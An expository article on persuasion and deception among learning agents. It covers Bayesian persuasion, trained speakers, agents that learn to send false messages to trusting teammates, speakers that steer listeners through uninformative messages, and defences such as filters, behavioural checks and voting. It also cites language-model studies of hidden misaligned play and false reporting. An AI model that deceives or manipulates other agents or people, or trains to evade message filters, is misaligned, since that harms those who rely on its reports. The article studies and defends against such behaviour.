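| 1 | 1/3 | No | 0 | 0 |

The professor's best rule is to recommend half of the weak students, which gives the professor 2/3 and the employer 0. This relies on the employer hiring when indifferent, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume. Lin and colleagues avoid the tie by having the professor recommend slightly fewer than half. The two payoffs add up to 2/3 under both this rule and the honest one, so the total reward would not show that the professor gets all of it.

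Without commitment, the professor could not get any of this. If the employer trusted recommendations, the professor would recommend every weak student as well, and the letters would become worthless. More generally, the professor always wants the student hired, so would always send whichever letter was most likely to achieve that. Every letter in use would therefore give the same chance of being hired, and since most students are weak, that chance would be zero.

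Commitment therefore raises the professor's payoff by 2/3 per student and leaves the employer's unchanged. In machine learning, it can come from freezing the speaker's weights or from updating the speaker much more slowly than the listener. Garrido-Merchán treats both as forms of commitment because they keep the speaker's rule stable long enough for the listener to adapt to it.

### A listener with its own evidence

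A speaker's power also depends on what else the listener knows. Suppose the employer interviews each student, the interview is right three times out of four, and the professor never learns the result. Even without letters, the employer hires everyone who does well in the interview, because 60% of those students are strong. The professor gets 5/12 and the employer gets 1/12.

Under the old rule, the employer no longer always follows the professor's recommendation. If the professor recommends half of the weak students, a recommended student who interviewed badly has only a 1/4 probability of being strong, so the employer rejects that student. The professor's best rule still uses two letters. The first gets a student hired whatever the interview shows, and the professor writes it for 3/8 of the strong students and 1/16 of the weak ones. Everyone else gets the second letter, and the employer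 hires them only if they interview well. The professor now receives 23/48, or about 0.48, and the employer still gets 1/12.

The employer uses its own observation only after the second letter, so the first letter works as a command and the second as a weak report. The interview reduces the professor's gain from the letters from 2/3 per student to 1/16, but the employer still gains nothing from them.

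The revelation argument still applies in a modified form. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) writes each message as a list of recommended actions, one for each type of listener. A rule is persuasive if every type has reason to follow its own entry. In the example, the two letters are "hire either way" and "hire only after a good interview".

To design these letters, the professor has to know how reliable the interviews are. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows that a speaker can do without this knowledge if it has enough rounds to experiment. The listener has two actions and a private source of information that works the same way in every round, and the speaker observes only the listener's actions. Over $T$ rounds, the paper's algorithm loses a total of roughly order $T^{3/4}$ compared with a speaker that knows how the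 source works. The average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. With enough rounds, the speaker does nearly as well as if it had known how the source works, although the listener's private information still limits what it can achieve.

### Training a speaker to persuade

Most of this theory takes the states, probabilities and rewards as given. Lin and colleagues defined the Markov signaling game so that speakers could learn to persuade by trial and error over many steps. At each step, the speaker sees the state $s$ and the listener's observation $o$, and sends a message $m$ with probability $\varphi_\eta(m|s,o)$, where $\eta$ stands for the speaker's weights. The listener takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a|o,m)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the listener's weights. The state and the action determine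 both agents' rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The message is cheap talk because it doesn't directly affect the rewards or those probabilities.

To train the speaker, Lin and colleagues derive what they call the signaling gradient:

$$\nabla_\eta V^S(s) \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[W^S(s,a)\,\big(\nabla_\eta \log \varphi_\eta(m|s,o) + \nabla_\eta \log \pi_\theta(a|o,m)\big)\Big]$$

Here $V^S$ is the speaker's expected return, and $W^S(s,a)$ is its expected return once the listener has taken action $a$ in state $s$. The first term makes a message more likely if a good outcome for the speaker followed it. The second describes how a change in the speaker's weights changes the listener's choice of action. The plain policy gradient treats a message as an ordinary action and contains only the first kind of term. Lin and colleagues argue that it is biased because it leaves out the speaker's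 effect on the listener's policy.

Whether the plain gradient misses anything depends on the channel. It weights each message by the average return that follows it, and that average already covers the listener's possible responses. If messages are separate symbols and the listener's weights are fixed, changing the speaker's weights does not alter the listener's response to a given symbol. The second term is then zero, and the plain gradient is correct on average. The second term is useful when the message varies smoothly with the speaker's weights, because the speaker can then work out which small change to the message would change the listener's response. Lin and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick to obtain such gradients from sampled messages. This resembles DIAL, except that the speaker is trained on its own reward. In principle, the second term could also cover how the speaker's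 messages affect what the listener learns, but Lin and colleagues leave this for future work.

Their second problem was keeping the listener responsive to messages. In theory, the speaker can send only action recommendations, but Lin and colleagues argue that this "dictatorship" works badly while both agents are learning. With only as many messages as actions, the listener either takes the recommended action or ignores the message. An untrained speaker will often recommend actions that hurt the listener, which gives the listener a reason to stop following. Once it has stopped, neither agent can restore communication alone. Lin and colleagues therefore propose sending information about the state, with more possible messages than actions. The speaker can then use several messages for the same purpose, and the listener can respond to each with a mixture of actions, so one bad message does less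 damage.

With such messages there is no recommended action to put into the obedience constraint. The extended obedience constraints compare the listener's response to the message it received with its response to any other message $m'$:

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\varphi_\eta(m|s,o)\sum_a \big[\pi_\theta(a|o,m) - \pi_\theta(a|o,m')\big]\,W^L(s,a) \ge 0$$

The weight $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs under the current policies, and $W^L$ is the listener's expected return from an action. When the speaker sends $m$, the listener should do at least as well by responding to $m$ as by acting as if it had received $m'$. Lin and colleagues prove that the speaker's best outcome is the same under these constraints as under the original ones. During training, they add a penalty to the speaker's objective whenever its messages violate a constraint.

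The new constraints only compare responses that the listener already has. An employer that ignores the letters and hires everyone, or no one, satisfies the constraints because it responds to every letter in the same way. The constraints therefore do not rule out babbling, and depend on the listener's own training to get rid of bad responses.

### What the trained speakers did

In the letter game, Lin and colleagues compared five ways of training the professor. The employer learned with a standard algorithm that uses a critic.

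| How the professor learned | Outcome reached | Professor's and employer's payoffs at that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Letters ignored | 0 and 0 |
| Signaling gradient | Letters ignored | 0 and 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Policy gradient with obedience constraints | Professor's best rule | Close to 2/3 and 0 |
| Signaling gradient with obedience constraints | Professor's best rule | Close to 2/3 and 0 |

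DIAL produces honest letters because it ignores the speaker's own reward. In the other four cases, the outcome depended on the obedience constraints, not the choice of gradient. Lin and colleagues expected the two gradients to perform alike here because one student's quality doesn't affect the next student's. The penalty probably works as a substitute for commitment. A professor trained only on hires gains from each extra recommendation until the employer stops trusting the letters, and the penalty keeps the professor from recommending that many students.

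This experiment does not test the argument against dictating actions. The professor had two messages and the employer had two actions, so the successful speakers had only as many messages as they needed to recommend an action. Which message came to mean "strong", 0 or 1, varied between runs.

The second task, Reaching Goals, takes place on a small grid with a red apple and a green apple. Only the listener can move. It gets a reward for reaching the green apple, while the speaker gets one when the listener reaches the red apple. At each step, each agent also gets a penalty that depends on how far the listener is from that agent's apple. In the main experiments, the listener sees only its own position, while the speaker sees everything and sends a message in the form of a map. An episode lasts 50 steps, and a collected apple reappears at a random place.

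Lin and colleagues used grids of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 cells. The conflict is sharper on the larger grid because two apples placed at random share a cell one time in 25, compared with one time in 9 on the smaller grid, and the detours between them are longer. They present the results as learning curves over at least 15 runs and conclude that the signaling gradient was essential to persuasion over many steps on both grids, unlike in the letter game.

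On the 3 by 3 grid, the speaker earned most when the listener saw nothing, less when it saw its own position, and least when it also saw the green apple. As in the interview example, a listener that knows more has less to gain from the speaker's messages.

### How far obedience protects the listener

The obedience constraint holds only on average over the situations in which the speaker sends a given message. Half of the students hired under the professor's best rule are weak, and the employer would have been better off refusing them. The harm can also be concentrated in rare cases. Suppose the speaker sends the same message in 100 equally likely situations, and following it raises the listener's reward by 1 in 99 of them and lowers it by 90 in the other. The constraint is still satisfied, so the speaker can use the listener's trust to get it to make the harmful move.

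The constraint also doesn't guarantee the listener any gain, and a speaker that maximises its own reward will usually leave it almost none. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the listener in a weak position, and propose requiring that it gain at least a margin $\epsilon$ from the messages. In the letter game, if recommendations had to be worth at least 0.1 per student to the employer, the professor could recommend only 35% of the weak students and would get 0.57 instead of 0.67. In their experiments, a larger margin or a heavier penalty made the letters more honest, but only up to a point. The designer has to impose the margin, because a self-interested speaker has no reason to offer one to a listener that obeys without it.

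A margin may benefit the speaker if the listener has to work out the rule for itself. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the listener does this over repeated rounds, acting on its current estimate and then seeing the true state. Under the professor's best rule, a recommended student is as likely to be weak as strong. An employer that judged by its last 21 recommended students would see more weak than strong ones half the time, and would then stop hiring. If the professor recommended only 35% of weak students, this would happen about one time in five.

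Lin and colleagues' method also needs access to the listener. The speaker uses the listener's policy and estimated returns to apply the constraints, and the signaling gradient passes through the listener's network. Such access is normal in simulated training, where the designer controls both agents. Lin and colleagues suggest treating the listener as a practice partner, so that the speaker should later be able to persuade any rational agent. But the letter experiments produced opposite codes in different runs, so a new employer would need some experience with that particular professor to know which message meant "strong".

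A listener that plans ahead is harder to steer. The original constraint assumes that the listener cares only about the current decision, but reinforcement learning agents usually maximise rewards over many steps. Under the professor's best rule, the employer gets 0 whether it obeys or not, so it loses nothing by refusing every student until the professor becomes more honest. Meanwhile, the professor loses 2/3 per student. Lin and colleagues note that the best policy for such a listener is unclear. They cite a proof by Gan and colleagues that finding the speaker's best rule against a far-sighted listener is NP-hard, which means no algorithm can solve every such problem efficiently unless P = NP. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient listener could punish messages it doesn't want, and so train a speaker that values future rewards to use the code the listener prefers.

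The listener may also have other sources of information. Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, consider several agents that each receive signals from multiple sources and choose one to use before acting. One source belongs to a designer with its own, possibly hostile, goal, and the others send signals without any strategy. In their model, an agent obeys by choosing the designer's signal, so that signal has to be more useful than the others. They find that the designer cannot bring about every behaviour it might want, because the agents' actions must also form an equilibrium.

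## What happens when listeners trained to trust their teammates meet a self-interested speaker?

The obedience constraint protects only a listener that knows the speaker's current rule for choosing messages. An agent trained in a team has had no reason to question its teammates' rules, because everyone's messages served the same goal. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) had one member of such a team start to pursue only its own reward. That agent learned to send false messages, and its teammates kept acting on them.

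### A team with one self-interested member

The agents move on a grid and communicate through a graph neural network, which links agents that are within range of each other. Each agent converts its observation, a map of its surroundings, into a vector of numbers and sends it to the agents it is linked to. The receivers combine the vectors and pass the result on, so information can reach agents several links away. A final network turns each agent's combined information into probabilities for its next move.

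There were three tasks:

- In coverage, six agents explore a 24 by 24 grid with obstacles in 40% of its cells. An agent earns 1 whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited.
- In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid. The agents start on the left, but only cells on the right earn a reward.
- In path planning, sixteen agents move around a small warehouse for 50 steps. Each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell.

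At first, all the agents trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team's weights and replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which they trained with the gradient

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j|z)\, A^n(s)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^n$ stands for the self-interested agent's weights, $z$ for all the agents' observations, and $\pi^j(a^j|z)$ for the probability of the action agent $j$ took. The advantage $A^n(s)$ measures how much agent $n$'s return exceeded its critic's prediction.

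The sum runs over all the agents. The term for $j = n$ is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes agent $n$'s own profitable moves more likely. The other terms concern its teammates' moves. The teammates' weights are frozen, but their moves still depend on $\theta^n$, because agent $n$ uses $\theta^n$ to compute the messages that enter their networks. Suppose a teammate turns away from an unvisited corner and agent $n$ collects the reward there. The advantage is positive, so the update changes agent $n$'s messages to make the teammate more likely to turn away in similar situations.

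A version of DIAL for self-interested speakers would work the same way. The formula leaves out the teammates' rewards, but nothing in it rewards false messages or harm to the team.

### What the messages were worth

The experimenters also tested a self-interested agent that could not send messages, to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of selfish movement. The table shows average returns over 100 episodes.

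| Task | Agent | Everyone cooperative | One self-interested agent, silent | One self-interested agent, sending messages | After the team trains again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Average teammate | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Self-interested agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Average teammate | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
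| Path planning | Average teammate | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning | Self-interested agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. When silent, it earned less than its average teammate in every task, so its advantage came from the channel. Its teammates would have been better off without a channel, since cooperative teams that had none earned 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 per agent in the three tasks, more than the misled teammates did.

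In the two coverage tasks, the messages mostly shifted reward from the teammates to the self-interested agent. It gained 58.2 in the first task, and its five teammates lost a total of 65.0. In the second, the figures were 63.3 and 63.5. In path planning, it gained only 19.9, but its fifteen teammates lost a total of 286.5. An agent indifferent to its teammates' rewards has no reason to give up even a small gain to spare them a large loss.

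To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct cooperative agents' observations from their encodings. The decoded messages from cooperative agents matched what those agents had seen, but the self-interested agent's messages showed false maps of the area it had covered or, in path planning, a false goal.

Poor reconstruction alone would show only that the self-interested agent had switched to a different code. But its teammates' weights were frozen, so they still interpreted every message by the old code, which the decoder had learned. A second decoder, trained on the combined information inside each agent, showed that the teammates' picture of what the whole team had covered was also wrong. They still chose their own moves, but based them on this wrong picture. This is strong evidence that the self-interested agent steered them with false reports.

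In the XOR task, a speaker could steer a listener with reports only if it had the information the listener would combine them with. The self-interested agent encodes only its own observation, so it cannot tailor its messages to what each teammate observes. Training through its teammates' networks probably made up for this, because such training favours messages that lead to useful responses on average.

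The manipulation also depended on competition. In another experiment, a wall divided the grid, and the self-interested agent covered one half alone while its teammates covered the other. The agents could still communicate across the wall, but the self-interested agent had nothing to gain from its teammates' mistakes and did not learn to cause them. Whether it sent messages made no difference to any agent's return.

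The last condition was that the listeners had stopped learning. They had learned to trust messages when trust was justified, and later experience could not change their response. Something similar can happen to language models. In the coordination games of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), models that kept cooperating with adversarial peers earned 5.4 times less than models that were quicker to defect.

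### Letting the listeners learn again

The simplest remedy is to resume the listeners' training with the self-interested agent present. This brought the teammates close to their original returns, as the last column of the table shows. The self-interested agent earned less than it had when it was silent, so its messages no longer gave it any advantage.

The test was easy for the listeners, though, because only they were learning. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work. A speaker that was also learning might look for new false messages that the retrained team would believe. The team also has to meet the self-interested agent before it can adapt, and it suffers losses until it does.

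Training against one deceptive speaker may not help a listener much against another. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, trained an agent in alternation with attackers that could rewrite two of its incoming messages. They then tested it against attackers that learned to minimise its reward. The agent did no better than one that had never trained with attackers, and at times both did worse than an agent that received no messages. Attackers that try to minimise the listener's reward are a harsher test than a speaker that only pursues its own. Still, the result suggests that the recovery in the coverage tasks depended a lot on the speaker's policy staying fixed.

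### Comparing messages with one another

A listener that receives several messages can check whether they are consistent. Agents that are close to each other see much of the same ground, so their honest messages should agree about it. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) builds a filter on this idea. A statistical model learns how the encodings of honest agents vary with the distance between them. The listener uses this model to compare hypotheses about which neighbours are truthful, and gives each neighbour a confidence between 0 and 1. It then weights each message by that confidence.

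They tested the filter on the coverage task. It reduced the ground the self-interested agent covered from 430% of an average teammate's to 82%. The team's total coverage after 58 steps, the time an ideal team would need to finish, rose from 64% to 92% of what a fully cooperative team achieved.

The filter worked much less well against an agent that had trained with it in place. That agent covered 238% as much ground as an average teammate, not much less than the 269% it covered when the experimenters switched the filter off. Mitchell and colleagues argue that some such weakness is unavoidable. If a filter lets all honest messages through, a capable speaker can make its false messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. The filter then limits only how far the speaker can depart from the truth, and in this experiment that limit still let the agent cover nearly a third of the ground in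 a team of six.

In an honest team, the filter barely reduced coverage. Taking the median of the incoming messages, a cruder method, cut an honest team's coverage to 71% of its normal level because it also removed most of the useful information. But the filter needs an assumption about how many liars there might be. In a separate classification task with eight agents, two of which sent misleading messages, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two liars and 57.8% when it allowed for only one.

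This filter considers only the messages from a single moment. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Herald, which also uses earlier messages. Herald is a small network between the channel and a listener whose policy stays frozen. It predicts each teammate's next message from earlier messages and the listener's own state. It then scores the real message by how far it departs from the prediction, accounting for the prediction's uncertainty, and adjusts the score using the other teammates' messages. If Herald rejects a message, it gives the listener a predicted one instead.

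Hu and colleagues tested Herald in a scenario from the video game StarCraft II where six agents lost 90% of their genuine messages. Without any attack, the team won 52.5% of its battles with Herald, compared with 57.9% when every message arrived. The attackers altered parts of messages at random, replayed old ones, or chose the changes that would push the listener furthest from its original action, which did the most damage. Checking messages restored the team's performance, even when attackers took over whole agents, which had not happened in training.

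When attackers altered only 10 of a message's 33 fields, however, the team sometimes won more often without checking, because the altered messages still contained a good deal of accurate information. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate checker for each kind of attack, so a listener would have to know in advance which kind to expect. The earlier filter had the most trouble with attackers that learned to evade it in pursuit of their own reward, and none of the attackers in this study learned to do that.

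### Comparing messages with behaviour

False messages can also conflict with what the speaker does. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, have each listener ask what it would have done in the speaker's place. The speaker sends its observation $o'$ in readable form, and the listener then sees the speaker take action $a$. The action counts as consistent with the message if

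$$\max_{a'} A(o',a') - A(o',a) \le \rho$$

where $A$ is the advantage that the listener's own critic assigns to an action and $\rho$ is a tolerance. In other words, if the report were true, the speaker's action should have been nearly as good as the best one available. An agent that reports that everything to its left is already covered, and then moves left, probably fails the test. Each listener starts out trusting everyone completely and adjusts its trust as consistent and inconsistent actions accumulate. It decides whether to use a teammate's messages according to that trust.

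In the coverage task, this behavioural check protected the team about as well as a filter trained to recognise honest encodings. After the cooperative agents trained again alongside the self-interested one, their honest messages changed, and the learned filter became ineffective because it had been trained on the old ones. The behavioural check worked as well as before without new training. Designers who retrain the agents may therefore need to retrain a learned filter too.

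A check of this kind makes lying less rewarding. An agent that claims to have covered an area can pass only by behaving as though it had, which means staying away from the cells it wanted to keep for itself. A speaker might still find lies that fit its behaviour and benefit it. Piazza and Behzadan did not train their self-interested agent against the check, so the experiment doesn't show how many such lies there are.

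The check also requires the listener to share the speaker's policy or have access to it, and to have a critic, which designers normally discard after training. The listener must be able to evaluate the reported observation, so the original system's encoded messages would not work. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) replaces neural messages with symbolic ones partly to make them readable, and notes that methods for detecting malicious messages typically add communication stages, which makes training and deployment require more resources. In Piazza and Behzadan's tests, the listeners also distrusted honest teammates more often than they trusted the dishonest one.

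Finally, the speaker's actions must be visible. *Even More Deception* (2026) describes language models playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players talk publicly but vote and use special abilities in private. When the experimenters gave some players misaligned objectives, those players' private actions changed substantially, but their public messages showed little sign of it. The other players mostly failed to identify them, even with extra guidance.

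An observer who can see all the agents may be able to identify an unreliable one without comparing its behaviour with its messages. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) does this for simulated traffic lights that exchange information with their neighbours. The method summarises how each light moves from one combination of situation and action to the next, adds statistics on how the trained system weights its communication links, and ranks the lights by how unusual they are. Murimi measures success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty light ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

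| Number of lights | What the 10% of faulty lights do | Evidence used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Act on inverted observations | Behaviour and communication | 0.843 |
| 25 | All aim for the same signal phase | Behaviour only | 0.917 |
| 100 | Each repeat one fixed action | Behaviour and communication | 0.982 |
| 100 | All aim for the same signal phase | Behaviour and communication | 0.982 |

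No single kind of evidence worked best against every fault. The faulty lights were also easier to detect than a self-interested speaker would be, because they followed simple fixed rules that were not designed to hide their faults. Murimi treats detection and response as separate problems. The system can cut a light's links once the method has flagged it, but ranking the lights accurately does not guarantee that cutting links will improve traffic.

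### Acting on a vote

A listener can also limit the influence of false messages without finding out who sent them. In the method of Sun and colleagues, an agent in a team of $N$ receives $N-1$ messages, but during training it sees only a random subset of $k$ of them at each step. Once deployed, it works out which action it would take for each subset of size $k$ and chooses the most common one. If actions are continuous quantities such as speeds, it takes the median.

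Suppose an agent receives eight messages, two of them false, and uses subsets of two. There are 28 pairs. Fifteen contain only honest messages, and the other 13 contain at least one false one. If an action gets 14 or more votes, at least one honest pair must have voted for it. The liars can therefore never make the agent take an action that no honest pair would have supported, whatever they send and however well they know the agent's policy. In general, the winning action must get more than

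$$\binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

votes, where $C$ is the number of false messages. If this holds at every step, along with the requirement that honest subsets outnumber contaminated ones, the agent's return is at least as high as the worst it could have got from random subsets of honest messages.

In a game where nine agents search for food, agents that voted over pairs did about as well with one or two corrupted messages as with none. With three corrupted messages, more than the guarantee covers for pairs, they still did better than the alternatives. Unlike the filters above, the method assumes nothing about what false messages look like, so a speaker cannot defeat the guarantee by training against it.

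The drawback is that the agent never combines more than $k$ messages at a time. With larger subsets, it performs better in an honest team but tolerates fewer liars. With eight messages and subsets of three, even two liars would contaminate 36 of the 56 subsets. The number of calculations also grows quickly with the size of the team. The agent can vote over a random sample of subsets instead, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

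The guarantee rules out actions that only liars support, but it still allows poor actions that an honest subset supports because that subset lacks an important fact. The method works best when honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar decisions.

### When only one speaker has the facts

The guarantee requires $C < (N-1)/2$, so fewer than half of the messages can be false. With eight messages, it can cover up to three liars if the agent considers messages one at a time. With three messages, it can cover one. The basic speaker-listener task has two agents and one message, so $C$ must be zero, and the guarantee applies only when the speaker is honest.

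Adding speakers doesn't help if they have no evidence of their own. Suppose only one of eight speakers can see the goal. Its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 contain no information about the goal. If the listener takes a default action when it doesn't know the goal, that action wins the vote by 21 to 7. This protects the listener if the informed speaker lies, but it also stops the listener from using a true message.

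The other checks have the same problem. A filter that compares messages needs a second message about the same fact. The behavioural check needs a speaker that acts, and the speaker in the basic task can't move. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reduces a team's dependence on a few channels by having an adversary block the most important ones during training. This spreads communication more evenly, but it can't give the other agents facts that only one agent can observe.

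Two recent experiments with language models show how important it is for a listener to have a second source of information. In one, from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the first agent learns the true values of cells on a map and sends reports to the second, which chooses a cell using only those reports. The first agent then chooses from the remaining cells. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false. Most of the false reports changed a value slightly, such as from 2 to 1, which altered the second agent's preferences while keeping the reports plausible.

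In *Colosseum* (2026), by contrast, agents spread false claims through a network, such as that a colleague was unavailable all week. The other agents often put little trust in these claims when the network was compact enough for them to check with others nearby. Even so, adding adversaries generally reduced the group's performance.

A listener with a single informed speaker has to rely on its own evidence. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) reports that learned signals favoured the speaker when the listener's private observations were poor and favoured the listener when they were good. A listener that is still training can also learn from the results of its actions, if those results show whether the message was true.

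When neither is enough, a designer can give the listener a way to check the facts directly. *Verification Required* (2026) studies listeners that can use tools to verify some of a speaker's claims, and scores them partly on whether their checks are worth the resources they use. The speaker can still exaggerate anything the tools can't check. Verification also doesn't help if the speaker makes no claims, which may be the case when it gains control through uninformative messages.

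## Can a speaker gain control through messages that carry no useful information?

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a speaker can change how quickly a listener learns and, in some tasks, choose what the listener does after training, even when the listener already sees everything relevant to its task. The speaker's messages add nothing to what the listener can see for itself. Unlike the self-interested agent in the coverage task, this speaker doesn't need false reports.

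### The Cheap Talk MDP

A Cheap Talk MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent that sees the full state of its environment. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A Cheap Talk MDP adds a set of messages and a function $f$ that assigns one message to each state. In state $s$, the listener observes the pair $(s, f(s))$ and draws its action from $\pi(a\,|\,s, f(s))$. The speaker chooses $f$ to serve its own objective.

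Lu and colleagues designed the setting to give the speaker as little power as possible:

- It only appends messages to the observation, so it can't hide or alter any part of the state.
- Its messages don't affect the rewards or the transition probabilities.
- The function $f$ is deterministic, so the speaker can't add randomness.
- The function stays the same while the listener trains, so the speaker can't make the environment seem to change.
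- The speaker sees neither the listener's actions nor its weights.

Jakob Foerster, one of the paper's authors, gave a possible example from finance on the podcast TalkRL. Traders can cheaply place orders far from the current market price, and a competitor's learning program might receive these orders as input along with the rest of the market data.

Each state always comes with the same message, so the message adds no information once the state is known ($H(m|s) = 0$). For the same reason, the causal influence of communication is zero throughout training, no matter how strongly the listener would respond to a different message.

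### What the speaker can't do to an ideal learner

Lu and colleagues prove two propositions about listeners that such a speaker can't influence. One concerns listeners that store what they learn in a table, with a separate row for each combination of state and message. If the listener's initial policy in each state is the same for every message, the speaker's choice of $f$ doesn't affect what the listener learns.

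Q-learning shows why. After the listener takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,f(s),a) \leftarrow Q(s,f(s),a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',f(s'),a') - Q(s,f(s),a)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The message only helps pick out the row. Since each state always comes with the same message, the listener uses one row per state and never visits the others. Under a different function, it would use different rows, but those rows would start with the same values and receive the same updates. The condition on the initial policy matters because a speaker could otherwise direct the listener to rows that happened to start with good or bad values.

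The other proposition is that a learner guaranteed to find an optimal policy in every MDP also finds one in a Cheap Talk MDP, whatever the speaker sends. This is because the pair $(s, f(s))$ can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP with the same rewards and transitions. Every policy for the original states has a counterpart for the pairs that earns the same return, so the best possible return is the same. The proposition doesn't cover how long the learner takes to find an optimal policy.

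Lu and colleagues conclude on the project page for *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2023) that any influence the speaker has must come from a failure in the listener's learning algorithm or in its function approximation. Function approximation means using a formula with adjustable weights, such as a neural network, instead of a table.

However, both propositions cover only the state-message pairs that occur in training. If the speaker switches to a new function afterwards, a table-based listener may use a row of its table that it has never updated, and it then behaves as it did before training. The speaker can therefore disrupt even this listener, but can't teach it to respond to an unfamiliar message in a particular way.

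### How a useless message becomes a command

A neural network applies the same weights to every pair instead of storing a separate row for each, so training on one pair also changes its response to others, including pairs that did not occur in training. This can give the speaker control, as a simplified case shows.

The state $s$ is 1 or −1, and the listener should go right when it is 1 and left when it is −1. The speaker sends two numbers, $m_1$ and $m_2$, which are also 1 or −1. The listener computes the score

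$$w_0 s + w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2$$

and goes right if it is positive and left if it is negative. All three weights start at zero. After each step, training adds the three inputs to their weights if the right action was to go right, and subtracts them if it was to go left.

During training, the speaker copies the state into both messages. In state 1, all three weights rise by 1. In state −1, all the inputs are −1, and subtracting them also raises each weight by 1. The weights therefore always have the same value, $w$. The listener acts correctly in both states after a single update, and nothing in its rewards indicates a problem.

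After training, the speaker stops copying the state. It sends 1 twice to make the listener go right and −1 twice to make it go left. The two messages together now outweigh the state.

| State | Speaker's target | Messages sent | Listener's score | What this listener does | What a table-based listener does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1, 1 | $3w$ | Goes right | Goes right |
| 1 | Left | −1, −1 | $-w$ | Goes left | Acts as it did before training |
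| −1 | Left | −1, −1 | $-3w$ | Goes left | Goes left |
| −1 | Right | 1, 1 | $w$ | Goes right | Acts as it did before training |

The messages have become commands, although the listener was never rewarded for obeying a message that contradicted the state. During training, relying on the messages and relying on the state led to the same actions, so the rewards did not favor relying on the state.

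### Training a speaker over whole lifetimes

In a neural network with many weights, it is hard to work out by hand which messages will have the desired effect, so Lu and colleagues trained the speaker by trial and error, using two levels of learning. At the lower level, a new listener learns the task from random weights using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the speaker's function stays fixed. At the higher level, the speaker gets a score based on the whole training run, and its weights change only after that. The next listeners then start again from random weights.

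The speaker learns through evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly different versions of a network and moves its weights towards those that scored best. This method uses only the final scores, so the listener can train for any number of steps. A gradient-based method would have to trace each message's effect through all the listener's later updates.

This procedure treats the listener's learning as something to influence. In the TalkRL interview, Foerster calls the wider line of research "opponent shaping". Ordinary reinforcement learning already accounts for how an agent's actions affect what others do later in the same episode. Opponent shaping also accounts for how those actions affect what the others learn from the episode.

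In the learning-speed experiments, the speaker's score was the listener's average reward over its entire training. One kind of speaker tried to lower this average and the other tried to raise it. The control experiments used two message functions, one during the listener's training and one afterwards. The researchers optimised the two together, so that the training messages would give the listener responses that the speaker could use with its later messages.

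The later function had only one chance to steer each trained listener, and it couldn't examine or practise on that listener's weights. But the speaker had already practised on many other listeners that had learned in the same way, so it could find messages that tend to work on any listener with that kind of training.

### Slower and faster learning

Lu and colleagues tested the effect on learning in four tasks. In Cartpole, the listener moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In Pendulum, it has to swing a pendulum up and hold it vertical, and in Reacher, it moves a robot arm towards a target. In Breakout, a video game, it uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

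Harmful speakers slowed the listeners' learning, and helpful ones sped it up. According to the project page, listeners with a helpful speaker balanced the pole for the full 200 steps, held the pendulum upright and reached the target. With a harmful speaker, the Cartpole listener learned to balance the pole but often ran into the edge of the track before 200 steps. The Pendulum listener seemed to have learned only to spin the pendulum, and the Reacher listener spun instead of heading straight for its target.

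In recordings of both kinds of listener, the messages and actions appeared closely correlated. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the messages strongly influenced the policy. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since both the messages and the actions depend on the state. The change in learning speed is better evidence, because the listener's task and its observations other than the messages stayed the same.

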